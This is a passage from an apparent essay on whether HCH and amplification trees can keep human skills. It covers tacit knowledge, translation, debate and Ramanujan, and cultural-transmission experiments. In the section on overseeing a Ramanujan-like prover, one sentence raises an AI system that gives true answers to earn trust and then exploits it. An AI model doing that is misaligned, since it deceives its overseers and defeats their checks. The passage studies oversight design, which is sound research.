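The small size of the experiments is harder to fix. The longest relay had 41 turns and the largest evaluation tree had 195 assignments, while the ten-level tree described earlier has 88,573 copies. At the $25 an hour that Ought offered its contractors, running that tree once with people would cost about $550,000. If a method needs a tree of that size before it beats one person working alone, all of these experiments would have failed even if the method works. In a discussion of Ought's work, one researcher who thought amplification might succeed agreed that people may never be able to demonstrate it on a hard task, such as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook that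 none of them has read.

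## Tacit knowledge: what copies share and what they cannot write down

In many of the failures described so far, one more sentence would have helped. The root copy could have mentioned the householders' pipes, and a relay player could have written down the next step. Some knowledge is harder to pass on because the person who has it can't put it into words. A plumber may know from the feel of a wrench that a joint is about to crack, but be unable to write down how she knows.

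### Knowing more than one can tell

Harry Collins (2001), a sociologist of science, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea of tacit knowledge. Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was recognizing a face. People can pick out a face they know from among thousands, but they usually can't explain how. Polanyi noted that the police could recover some of this knowledge by asking witnesses to choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But a witness still has to match each picture to the face she remembers, and she can't explain how she does that either.

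The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in the 1940s between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. He argued that a skill can't consist only of knowing rules, because applying a rule well is itself a skill, which would need another rule, and so on forever. But knowing how isn't always tacit. A clerk who knows how to do long division can write down every step, and a beginner who follows the steps will get the right answer.

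Tacit knowledge also differs from knowledge that someone merely left unsaid. If anyone had asked the root copy whether the householders' pipes counted, it would have said yes at once. Asking the plumber more questions may not bring out what the plumber knows. Collins's definition, however, covers both cases, since it includes abilities that scientists can pass on in person but can't, or don't, set out in words or diagrams.

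### Which kinds resist writing

Collins separated these cases in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, which describes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but don't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, don't realise what the reader lacks, or have never noticed that they know it. In a tree, much of this knowledge is the same thing as lost context.

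Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on a person's body and brain. Polanyi worked out that to stay upright at a given angle of lean, a cyclist should steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. A learner can't use this rule because she would fall over before finishing the calculation. Collins remarked that she might manage it on a small asteroid, where weak gravity would make her fall slowly. People can therefore describe some somatic skills in writing even though nobody can learn them from the description.

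A tree has something like the asteroid's advantage for mental work. It can carry out a written procedure too long for any one person to do in her head by giving each step to a different copy and waiting for the result. But somebody has to write the procedure first, and the person with the skill may not know what the steps are.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A cyclist in traffic has to know whether a driver's wave means "go ahead" or "look out", and such customs vary between cities and change over time. Taber, who reviewed the book, reports that Collins thinks of individuals as parasites feeding on this shared knowledge. Collins believes that people can acquire it only by living among others, so it is the strongest candidate for knowledge that cannot be written down even in principle. It should still cause little trouble between copies of one person, because they all lived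 in the same society until they were copied, though it would matter more if the tree were still in use twenty years later.

### Building a laser from written instructions

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, had announced the device in early 1970. The laser needs an even discharge, but at normal air pressure electricity tends to jump through a gas in a single arc. Origin produced an even discharge by firing very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. The equipment was modest, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

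In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. Researchers learned to build it by visiting laboratories with a working laser, telephoning them or exchanging staff. Four of the twelve links through which the knowledge spread involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period.

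In a 2021 *Physics Today* interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described a detail that people missed when building a laser. The circuit diagram showed a wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Builders who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance (its tendency to oppose changes in current) stopped the laser from working. A visitor to a working laser would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and could have copied it without knowing why it was there.

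Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

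Some of these failures had more to do with rivalry than with the limits of writing. Scientists often answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything else. A member of Origin said that what people published was always enough to show they had done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Honest copies would have no reason to hold back. In 2021, Collins recalled that the journals had contained "very good information", but in 1974 he reported that some scientists thought the early articles would mislead more than help. If the articles were poor, we can learn less from the failures about what a good article could have achieved.

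Much of the missing knowledge was also easy to write down once someone had identified it, such as the instruction to keep the wire short. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by phoning the authors to check the measurements, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins accepted that someone might yet succeed from publications alone, and that a new experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well.

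But honesty would not have solved everything, because the people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. A British group gave up after its seemingly exact replica of a successful laser didn't work. If copies in a tree also didn't know which details mattered, they couldn't write down everything important however hard they tried.

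People twice tried to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Trees also pass knowledge through middlemen. When a copy deep in a tree learns something by doing a task, it reports to a copy that hasn't done the task, which reports to another. In strong HCH, a pointer could put the reader in touch with the copy that did the work. This is closer to a phone call than to a relayed report, but it still falls short of a visit.

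### What copies don't need to teach each other

The laboratories' staff shared a general training in physics, so they only had to pass on what was new about this laser. Copies of one person share far more. If she could already read French or tell when a contractor had padded a quote when she was copied, every copy can too. A tree that copies the right person doesn't have to train each copy the way a company trains each new employee.

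Even algebra depends on skills that nobody teaches as rules. Collins pointed out that a pupil has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, but not necessarily the same thing in two different problems. He argued that a complete list of such rules may be impossible to write. Copies don't need one, because they can rely on a shared skill without describing it in their messages. For example, one copy can ask another "Does this quote look padded?" if every copy can recognize padded quotes.

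Copies don't automatically share the skill that one of them gains during the task. The copy counting lead pipes may develop a feel for the city's patchy records, which another copy could develop by spending fifteen minutes with them. But if a skill takes longer to learn than one copy has, that copy must pass it on half-learned. The reader worried about this with learning calculus in single days, and researchers have since measured how well people can do it.

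Copies can also lose the use of a skill that they all have, if it works only when they see the whole of something.

### Skills that need the whole task

The French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à son frère" means "He stood his brother up." Suppose three copies of a fluent French speaker each translate one piece. They return "he put down", "a rabbit" and "for his brother". Each answer is reasonable, but the combined translation is wrong. Any of the copies would have understood the sentence immediately if she had seen all of it.

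Wei Dai used translation to argue against cutting tasks into very small pieces. A translator has learned from many sentences how one language corresponds to another, but she can't inspect this knowledge and can use it only by reading a sentence and noticing which translation comes to mind. Saunders wrote in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that low-bandwidth oversight, which lets each copy see only a few words, requires her not to use any of this knowledge.

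In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano agreed that people can't break some of their abilities into pieces, and credited Wei Dai with the example. He proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. After enough rounds, the system might contain no knowledge of French and be able only to suggest that the user consult a dictionary. He called the person in such a tree an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He thought this might be acceptable if large groups of such overseers could still reason their way to anything else they needed.

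His security argument makes the loss hard to avoid. He wanted each sub-question to be simpler than the question it came from, and proposed to measure simplicity by how likely a question is to come up at random. "When did this happen?" is simple in this sense because it could come up in answering many questions, such as whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano calculated that if a copy asks 16 sub-questions, each must throw away about 5 bits of information about the original, so that anyone who reads it has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing where it came from. He expected to find a better definition, but any similar rule would remove context that a translator relies on.

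Wei Dai also thought the problem went well beyond translation. To split a request sensibly, a person has to understand what the user means, try to be helpful and know how to approach the task, and she relies partly on intuition for all of this. He expected that a tree that split up this work too would take requests too literally and misread them without noticing. This would be worse than losing knowledge of French, because a dictionary can't replace an understanding of what someone wants.

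Christiano called this a reasonable objection but not a decisive one. He hoped to find a small set of simple questions from which copies could build up competence, including at understanding users. The tree might also learn from people outside it. Wei Dai replied that the same problem would arise with an outside expert, because long exchanges might expose the expert to the dangerous inputs that narrow messages are supposed to block, while short ones would leave out what the tree needs to know.

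The objection is weaker when copies can read more. A translator with fifteen minutes can read a whole sentence and the pages around it, so she can use most of her skill. The difficulty returns when the text is too long for any copy to read in full, as with a novel whose narrator has to sound like the same person for 300 pages.

### Replacing a skill with explicit steps

Christiano also argued that a tree doesn't need the translator's intuition if it can do equally well another way. He suggested first turning the sentence into a detailed description of its meaning, then expressing that meaning in the other language. To find the meaning, a copy tries each way of cutting the sentence in two and asks other copies what each half could mean and which combinations are plausible. Copies can also ask whether a phrase is an idiom and look up how people use it. This should work for "poser un lapin",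 because a French speaker who is asked whether it is an idiom will recognise it.

The number of questions grows very quickly with the length of the sentence. A ten-word sentence can be repeatedly divided in two, until only single words remain, in 4,862 ways, and a twenty-word sentence in about 1.8 billion. A program that saved its answers would have to consider only 210 different phrases in the twenty-word sentence, but copies in separate branches can't normally see each other's results.

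Wei Dai asked Christiano to try the method on a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano sketched a breakdown that reached one meaning, and said that finding the other would take a much deeper tree and perhaps a very large database search. He remained optimistic because of a game he had often played, in which someone names a task that seems impossible to split and he suggests a way to split it. It seemed to him very hard to get stuck. But suggesting a plausible next step is much weaker evidence that the method works than finishing a translation.

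Correcting mistakes is also hard without intuition. A programmer fixing translation software can judge whether an intermediate result sounds right. Wei Dai pointed out that copies who see only fragments can't do this. Saunders suggested starting from a corrected translation and working backwards, asking at each step how the earlier answers should have been different. Wei Dai doubted that this would work when several mistakes could have produced the same bad sentence.

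Wei Dai could see only one sure way for the tree to match a good translation program, which was for the copies to carry out the program's arithmetic by hand, each acting as a "human transistor". This would work in principle, much as copies can carry out the steps of a Turing machine. But it would use neither the person's knowledge of French nor her judgement about whether the program was doing something harmful. Christiano replied that the copies could use a different method that performed better than the program, but he could offer only the rough sketch.

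Another participant in the discussion thought that explicit reasoning with a very large budget could beat intuition on enough types of problem to make the approach worthwhile. He also said that if intuition gave clearly better results and more work couldn't close the gap, this would be a giant hole in the case for HCH. He expected explicit reasoning to be generally better where people judge it better than their own intuitive work. Wei Dai agreed, but objected that a tree may have to reason explicitly even when people don't judge it better.

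### The image game, step by step

People can also recognise a picture without being able to fully explain how. Christiano's main evidence that a tree could do without this skill was the debating game described earlier, inspired by Geoffrey Irving, in which the judge looks at only one pixel.

Suppose the picture has a million pixels, and the honest debater says it shows a cat because of the pointed ears. Her opponent denies that the left ear is pointed. She answers that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the ear from the background, and he disputes one of the lines. She says the pixels along one side of the line are darker than those on the other, and he points to a pixel where he says this is false. The judge looks at that pixel and sees who is right.

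If every claim rests on ten simpler claims, six steps lead from the whole picture to a single pixel. The complete tree contains 1,111,111 claims, but the judge needs to consider only the 60 or so along one path. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras likewise describe debate as a process in which the debaters understand the whole tree and the human checks one path down it.

Each step must also be sound. Many dogs have pointed ears, so a dishonest debater could agree about every pixel and still insist that the picture shows a dog. The judge needs to know which features distinguish the two animals, and she can't learn that by looking at one more pixel.

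Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tested a simpler version with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a program that saw only a few. With six pixels, the judge identified 88.9% of the digits correctly, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. With four, it identified 85.2%, compared with 48.2% with random pixels. Debate can therefore help a judge that sees very little, at least when the debaters can see everything.

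A tree has no such debaters and must search for the lines and ears itself. A million pixels make about 500 billion pairs, and any pair could be the two ends of a line. Looking for edges in small patches and then joining them up would be more sensible, but somebody would still have to write rules for recognising a cat from a list of edges. The game suggests that a chain of simple claims leads from the pixels to the cat, but it doesn't show how much work it would take to find that chain without seeing the cat first.

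Saunders suggested that a tree might recover some lost ability by searching through possible answers. If the picture must show one of 1,000 kinds of object, the tree can look for the best argument for each in turn. But in translation, five plausible choices for each of twenty words give about 95 trillion candidate sentences, even with the word order fixed.

Wei Dai pointed out that the game itself fails for some pictures. Someone who knows two people who look very alike can tell their photographs apart at a glance, but may not be able to say from memory what the difference is. As the honest debater, she would then have no first claim to make. She could compare the photographs and measure the distance between the eyes, but she would be discovering a new way to tell the two people apart, because she doesn't know how she already does it.

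### Could a tree match Ramanujan?

Alex Zhu raised the same problem about mathematics in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, often through flashes of insight that he couldn't explain. Zhu quotes a story in which Ramanujan hears a puzzle about a street of from 50 to 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find x and n.

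Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which solved the puzzle for streets of every possible length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem. He asked himself which one, and it came to him.

A tree could easily check the answer for this street. The two totals are equal whenever x² = n(n + 1)/2, and with n = 288 and x = 204 both sides are 41,616. It could even find these numbers without any insight by giving each of the 451 possible street lengths to a different copy. Finding the general solution is harder. One continued fraction that works is

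√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and so on, and every second value leads to a solution of the puzzle. From the eighth, 577/408, we get x = 408/2 = 204 and n = (577 − 1)/2 = 288. A copy can check this pattern in minutes, but somebody has to think of looking at √2.

Zhu thought that reasoning in explicit words could check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved most of them. He doubted that it could produce them, because he knew of no mathematician since who had reasoned as Ramanujan did. This only partly supports his doubt, because a tree might reach the same results by a different method. For example, mathematicians now have standard methods for the house puzzle. If the person in the tree were Ramanujan, every copy would have his intuition and could use it on any problem short enough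 to read in full.

Zhu considered a tree that must oversee an AI theorem-prover with intuitions like Ramanujan's. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposed that an overseer should be better informed than any simpler computation, so that the computation can't know something important that the overseer doesn't. Zhu took this to mean that the tree must be able to reproduce the prover's intuitions, though he said he might be wrong. The tree might instead trust a prover whose past theorems had all been true. But a participant in a related discussion warned that a system could give true answers to earn trust, then exploit it.

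Wei Dai guessed that the tree would have to reverse-engineer how and why the prover succeeds, then reason in the same way. He found this plausible but doubted that it would take little computation. Christiano had assumed that if a tree can simulate a computation with a budget of N, it needs only a small multiple of N to gain all the knowledge in the computation. If N is a million steps and the multiple is ten, the tree has ten million steps. If understanding the computation instead takes N squared steps, the tree needs a trillion, which is 100,000 times as many as it has.

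Wei Dai thought the work required might grow faster than any fixed power of N, because the tree might first have to develop new theories to explain why the prover works. Another commenter suggested a weaker requirement, under which the tree would treat any computation it couldn't understand within its budget as a potential problem. Developers who followed this rule might have to give up a prover like Ramanujan even if all its theorems were true.

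## Experiments on passing learned skill to the next person

A copy that learns a skill during its fifteen minutes has to pass it on before its time ends, even if it has only half learned it. Researchers who study how human culture grows have tested whether people can do this, using a method called the transmission chain. One person learns a task, passes something on to a second person and leaves. The second person learns from it, tries the task and passes something on to a third. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* describes this as a standard technique. In one version, the first person tries to memorise an invented language, and each later person learns it as the previous one remembered it.

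### How a chain resembles a tree

Four of these experiments let people pass on very different things:

| Task | People | One person's turn | What the next person received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a wheel roll faster | 140, in 28 chains of five | Five tries | The last two designs and their speeds, and in half the chains a written theory |
| Playing video games | 80, in ten chains of eight | Two lives in each game | A written message, which each player could edit |
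| Sorting pictures | 3,450, in 20 populations over twelve generations | 13 trials | Written descriptions and demonstrations from up to three people |
| Making stone tools | 184, in 30 chains of up to ten | Five minutes of learning, then up to twenty of work | Finished flakes, a demonstration, or teaching with or without speech |

Like copies in a tree, these people had short working lives and could pass on only a limited amount. They also had a reason to help, because the experimenters rewarded them for being useful to the next person. (The exceptions were the stone-tool groups in which nobody was allowed to teach.)

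In other ways a chain is quite different from a tree. Everyone in a chain attempts the whole task, whereas a copy in a tree answers one sub-question for the asker. The participants were also different people, and they soon found out how well they had done.

A tree can contain a chain, however. The root copy could give a new copy some old contracts and ask it to practise estimating the price of replacing a pipe, then write advice for the next copy. The root could then send the same request, with that advice attached, to another copy, and so on. Even weak HCH allows this, although each copy has to wait for the one before it to finish.

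### Learning video games from a written message

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues asked people to play ten simple video games. In one, the player has to pick up a key and reach a door without touching any monsters. In another, the player pushes boxes into holes. The instructions covered only which keyboard keys to use. Everyone after the first player in a chain also read a message from the previous player. After playing, they could edit the message and pass it on. Sessions typically took 47 to 57 minutes, or about five minutes a game.

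The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the number rose by about one and a half with each generation. Later players also finished levels with fewer key presses.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player after about the same number of lives, even though its players had less experience of their own to draw on. A lone player on her sixteenth life can remember the previous fifteen, while the eighth player in a chain remembers at most one and has to get everything else from a few sentences. This suggests that splitting up a long period of learning does not always waste most of it.

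The comparison is imperfect because the lone players came from an earlier experiment on a different website, and unlimited lives may have made them more willing to take risks. On the other hand, they could continue from the level where they had lost, while each new player in a chain had to start from the first level.

The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Players who did well made the most changes, so a struggling player often passed on good advice mostly intact. Sometimes one player finished the whole game, the next failed the first level, and the one after that finished the game again. The earlier calculation, in which only 35% of the context survived ten handoffs, assumed that each person retells everything in their own words. Here the text stayed the same unless a player had a reason to change it.

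Players did better when the message they received explained how the game worked or what to do. Statements such as "I don't know what this does" didn't clearly help, and neither did the message's length by itself. These findings are correlations. They also rely on a language model that labelled most of the sentences and agreed with human labels 78.5% of the time in a test. Tessler and colleagues warned that players might not have made the same progress if they had had to write a new message each time instead of being able to edit an existing one.

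*Language and Experience* (2025) repeated the design with simulated players over ten generations. The players improved in every game they hadn't mastered at the start. But some messages described only one of several good strategies, which steered later players away from the others and sometimes lowered their scores.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In an experiment in Lille, published in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues had found that advice narrowed people's search in a similar way. Students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible designs. Each student tried five designs, and the next student saw the last two of them and their speeds.

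The first generation's final wheels averaged 124 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds to travel the metre. By the fifth generation the average was 146, not far below the maximum of about 154. But the fifth generation didn't seem to understand the wheel any better than the first. After their five tries, the students answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5. Guessing would have given 3.3.

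Two designs contain only about 29 bits of information, not counting their speeds, which is close to the 27 bits that Christiano thought a low-bandwidth overseer could probably read safely. So a very small message can pass on real progress, at least when the reader can test the designs and vary them slightly. The writer also doesn't have to know why a design works, because the design already contains the improvement, as the metal frame did in the laser laboratories.

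In half the chains, students could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters. A good theory would have mentioned that weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and that weights further out at the top and right give it a better start. The fastest wheels balance these two effects. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only 6 got one that mentioned both effects, while 15 got one that mentioned only the first, 17 only the second, and 18 neither.

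Students who had read about keeping weights near the hub mostly built balanced wheels of that kind. They did better on questions about this effect and worse on questions about the other one. The opposite happened to students who had read only about the better start. Overall, theories made little difference to the speed of the wheels. Derex and his colleagues suspected that they would do more harm in a task with many factors, since learning about one would not make up for missing all the others. (They had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.)

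A tree could guard against this by sending the theory to some copies and only the results to others.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a team in Lyon disputes the claim that the students' understanding didn't improve. The team noticed that every question in the test offered "no difference" as an answer, which was always wrong. Students may have assumed that each of the three answers would be right about equally often. The team built its own wheel and wrote new tests without that option, and this time understanding did improve along the chain.

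In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. They reproduced the rise in speed, but argued that the task records only what people do, not what they understand. They also noticed that in all three experiments, people often did slightly worse on their first try than the person before them had just done. People seemed to want to explore for themselves before using what they had inherited.

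Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved in the Lille study, told Scientific American (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*) that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students hadn't moved the weights at random, and they had avoided changes that would obviously slow the wheel down. Derex and his colleagues had observed much the same thing. The experiments in all three cities therefore support the claim that wheels improve when people pass on results, but they don't show that people could improve them without any understanding.

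### Choosing whom to learn from

A better method can also die out because it is harder to learn. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues gave people six pictures with a hidden order. Participants could compare any two pictures, which swapped places if they were in the wrong order. They scored more for finding the full order with fewer comparisons.

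Many people settled on one of two methods. In the simpler one, the player compares the first picture with each of the others in turn, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. This always works and always takes 15 comparisons. In the other, which computer scientists call gnome sort, the player compares neighbours, and each result determines the next comparison. If two neighbours swap, she keeps moving the one that belongs earlier towards the front until it stops swapping, then returns to where she left off. Suppose the pictures start in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6. The player compares 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and 4 with 3, which swap. She checks 3 against 2, then compares 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, making six comparisons in total. The average for a randomly shuffled set is about 11.

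Of the 150 people in the first generation, who had nobody to learn from, 26 used the simpler method and 20 used gnome sort. People in later generations could learn from up to three people in the previous generation. They could see how well each person had scored before choosing whom to learn from, but only in half the populations.

By the last four generations, the simpler method was the most common in nine of the ten populations that chose without seeing scores, while gnome sort was the most common in eight of the ten that could see them. People with no teacher averaged 0.33 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. The later generations averaged 0.43 without visible scores and 0.51 with them.

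Even with a good teacher, most people failed to pick up the best strategies. Of those who learned from a high scorer, about 65% did not become high scorers themselves. Suppose that 13% of a generation use gnome sort, and that 35% of people who watch someone use it learn it. If each learner watches one person at random, the share falls to about 5% in the next generation. But if each learner sees the scores of eight people and watches the best, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the eight uses gnome sort, and the share rises to about 24%. (This is much simpler than the real experiment and leaves out people who discover the method for themselves.)

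In a follow-up, people worked alone for 52 trials, the same number that four generations had in total. They did better than the populations that couldn't see scores and worse than those that could. So passing knowledge on, even over twelve generations, does not necessarily beat letting one person keep practising.

A tree could imitate the more successful arrangement by having many copies attempt a task and passing on the methods of those that scored best. This would require a real measure of success, because an asker who picked the most convincing explanation would be selecting for persuasiveness, as in Wentworth's example of the gripping message. Copies of one person may also try fewer different methods than 150 strangers, and the process depends on somebody discovering the better method.

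Another follow-up found that people learned the complex methods mainly from demonstrations. Written descriptions helped too, but less.

### Teaching people to make stone tools

Making stone tools is a harder test of teaching with words. A person strikes a lump of flint with another stone so that a sharp flake breaks off. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) compared five ways of passing this skill along chains of people. One of two experimenters who already knew how to make the tools taught the first person in each chain. Some learners saw only finished flakes, and others also watched their tutor work. In a third group, the tutor could also slow down and adjust the learner's grip. A fourth group could also gesture, and a fifth could gesture and speak.

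The first learners in each chain produced a usable flake with about 3% of their blows when they had seen only finished flakes. Watching raised this to 4%, hands-on help to 6%, gestures to 7% and speech to 10%. Those who could speak with their tutors produced about 25 usable flakes each, compared with 16 for those who had seen only finished flakes.

This advantage faded along the chain, and by the fifth person the groups performed about equally well. Learners in the speaking group said less when they became teachers, and less of their advice was correct. Advice about the angle of the striking surface and the ridges on the stone soon disappeared, while advice about the edge of the surface survived longer. Morgan and colleagues blamed the short lessons, since real toolmakers take years to develop the skill. They expected the gains to last longer if people had time to practise between lessons.

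In that experiment, speech always came with gestures and demonstrations. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested speech alone with 71 students and one skilled tutor. Students who received only spoken instruction did no better than those who received none. Those taught with gestures did better, and adding speech to gestures made no significant difference. Morgan and colleagues had reported strong evidence across their six measures that speech had an advantage over gestures in the earlier experiment, but Cataldo and colleagues argued that the advantage was not significant.

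On two of three questions, students who received only spoken instruction were more satisfied with their teaching than those who received none. A learner can therefore feel better taught without having learned anything useful, so asking readers in a tree whether written advice helped them would be a risky way to judge the advice.

### When words were enough

Words were most useful in the video games. A new player mostly needed facts about things she could see and name, such as which blocks were safe to touch. She already knew how to use the arrow keys, and she could check the advice within seconds. Copies share many more skills from the start than those players did, so they have less to learn from a written message.

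Demonstrations mattered more for sorting, but a tree could still pass them on. A demonstration of sorting is a sequence of comparisons, which a copy could write down or send a pointer to. This result is a good reason to send worked examples along with instructions. Making stone tools is different because the learner has to see and feel a movement. No written record fully replaces that, though a tree that only reads and writes rarely needs such skills. None of the four experiments tested judgement, such as telling when a contractor has padded a quote, which may be hard to describe even though it involves no physical movement.

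The game players improved and the toolmakers got worse, but this doesn't show that writing improves skills while speech loses them, because the experiments differed in other ways. The games began with someone who knew nothing, so later players had plenty to discover. The stone-tool chains began with a trained expert, whom a beginner was unlikely to match after five minutes of teaching. The toolmakers also had to remember what their tutor said, while the game players could look at the message as they played.

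Knowledge that took more explaining was often lost, even when it was valuable. Most theories about the wheel covered at most one of its two factors, the better sorting method usually lost out when people couldn't see scores, and toolmakers soon stopped giving correct advice about angles. Written messages can preserve such details, but only if someone recognises that they are worth keeping.

People in the wheel, game and sorting experiments could see how well they had done, which made it easier to pass on what they had learned. A copy that writes advice about pricing pipes may never learn what the city eventually paid, so after ten rounds of editing its advice could sound much more confident without being more accurate. The game players also had an easier job than the programmers in Ought's relay, because they could start again and test the advice without understanding someone else's unfinished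 work.

The length of the messages matters too. Eight players fit what they had learned about a simple game into about six sentences. Copies learning calculus from one another would need to write something closer to a textbook, and a copy with fifteen minutes could not read all of it, let alone improve it.

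## Inconsistent assumptions in separate branches

Copies that share every relevant skill can still produce a wrong combined answer if they make different assumptions about the same missing information. Each branch answers its question correctly under its own assumption, but the assumptions don't match.

Suppose the root copy asks its three questions about lead pipes without deciding where a pipe ends or which year's prices to use. As before, the counting branch finds 40,000 pipes in records that stop at the property line. The pricing branch works from contractors' quotes for the whole line, from the water main to the house, and answers $9,000. Because the work will take ten years, the disruption branch converts its $60 million into the prices of the tenth year, which gives $81 million at 3% annual inflation. The root copy multiplies the first two answers, adds the third and reports $441 million.

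To see how far off this is, suppose that replacing only the city's side costs $5,000 a house, and that 55,000 houses have lead somewhere along the line. There are then four consistent answers, each of which includes disruption:

| What counts as a pipe | Today's prices | Prices in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The city's side only (40,000 at $5,000) | $260 million | $349 million |
| The whole line (55,000 at $9,000) | $555 million | $746 million |

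The root's answer matches none of them. In today's prices, it is about 70% too high if the city replaces only its own side, and about 20% too low if the city replaces whole lines. It looks reasonable because it falls in the middle of the range. Someone who checked each branch separately would find nothing wrong, because the error appears only when the root copy multiplies one branch's count by another branch's price.

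Here the root copy may have had no context to omit, because it had never thought about which year's prices to use. Either year would have worked if every branch had used the same one.

### How often twenty branches agree

Suppose a larger tree has 20 branches that all rely on the word "pipe", and each independently picks the intended meaning 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 pick it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each branch to be right about 99.5% of the time. If the questions contain three equally ambiguous terms, the chance that every branch reads all three as intended is only about 5%.

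Comparing every pair of 20 branches takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons. Checking that they all use a single word the same way would take only 19, because branches that all agree with the first branch also agree with each other. But different pairs may depend on different assumptions. The counting and pricing branches both depend on where a pipe ends, while the pricing and disruption branches both depend on which year's prices to use. Unless someone knows in advance which branches share which assumptions, all 190 pairs need checking.

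### When copies make the same choice

These figures are for independent branches, but copies of one person are not independent. If 20 copies receive the same text, they will probably nearly all read it the same way. In the extreme case, all 20 pick the intended meaning 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time. That 95% is much better than the 36% for independent branches, but when the copies are all wrong, comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

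A real tree would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the copies all choose the same meaning in 80% of cases and choose independently in the other 20%. Then they all pick the intended meaning about 83% of the time, disagree about 13% of the time, and share the same mistake 4% of the time. Even a perfect comparison of all the branches would miss the shared mistakes, which make up about a quarter of the failures.

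Copies in different branches read different text because they have different questions and open different documents. A copy looking at records that stop at the property line will tend to think of a pipe as ending there too.

Sometimes the root copy needs the copies it asks to make different assumptions. Suppose it has to count the primes up to 10, and asks one copy about the numbers between 0 and 5 and another about those between 5 and 10. If both copies include the endpoints, the first finds 2, 3 and 5 and the second finds 5 and 7, for a total of five. If both exclude the endpoints, the first finds 2 and 3 and the second finds only 7, for a total of three. The right answer is four, and the root copy gets it only if exactly one of them counts the 5.

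### Agreeing without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people to name heads or tails, with a prize if an unseen partner named the same side. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Neither side is better, but heads comes to mind first, and people can expect their partners to notice this too. Schelling called an obvious choice like this a focal point.

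Two people picked at random from a large crowd that chose in those proportions would match about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. But 20 of them would all say heads less than 5% of the time. Twenty copies of one person should do much better, since whatever comes to mind first for one will probably come to mind first for the others.

Schelling's players knew they had to match someone, but the counting copy isn't told that a pricing copy exists, so it has no reason to consider what another copy would assume. The root copy could fix this by adding one sentence, such as "Another copy is working out the price of these pipes." Even then, the two copies could choose different places to stop, because the property line may be the obvious choice for a copy using the city's records and the house for one using contractors' quotes.

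In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a solution to such a problem can become a habit. The telephone exchange in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, once cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, each would find the line busy, and if both waited, neither would hear from the other. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back. The opposite rule would have worked just as well, but people kept to this one because they expected everyone else to.

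Copies inherit all the original person's conventions. If she has always quoted costs in today's prices, her copies will probably do so too. But people develop conventions for situations that come up repeatedly, and a hard question is likely to raise points for which she has no convention.

### A merger in the laboratory

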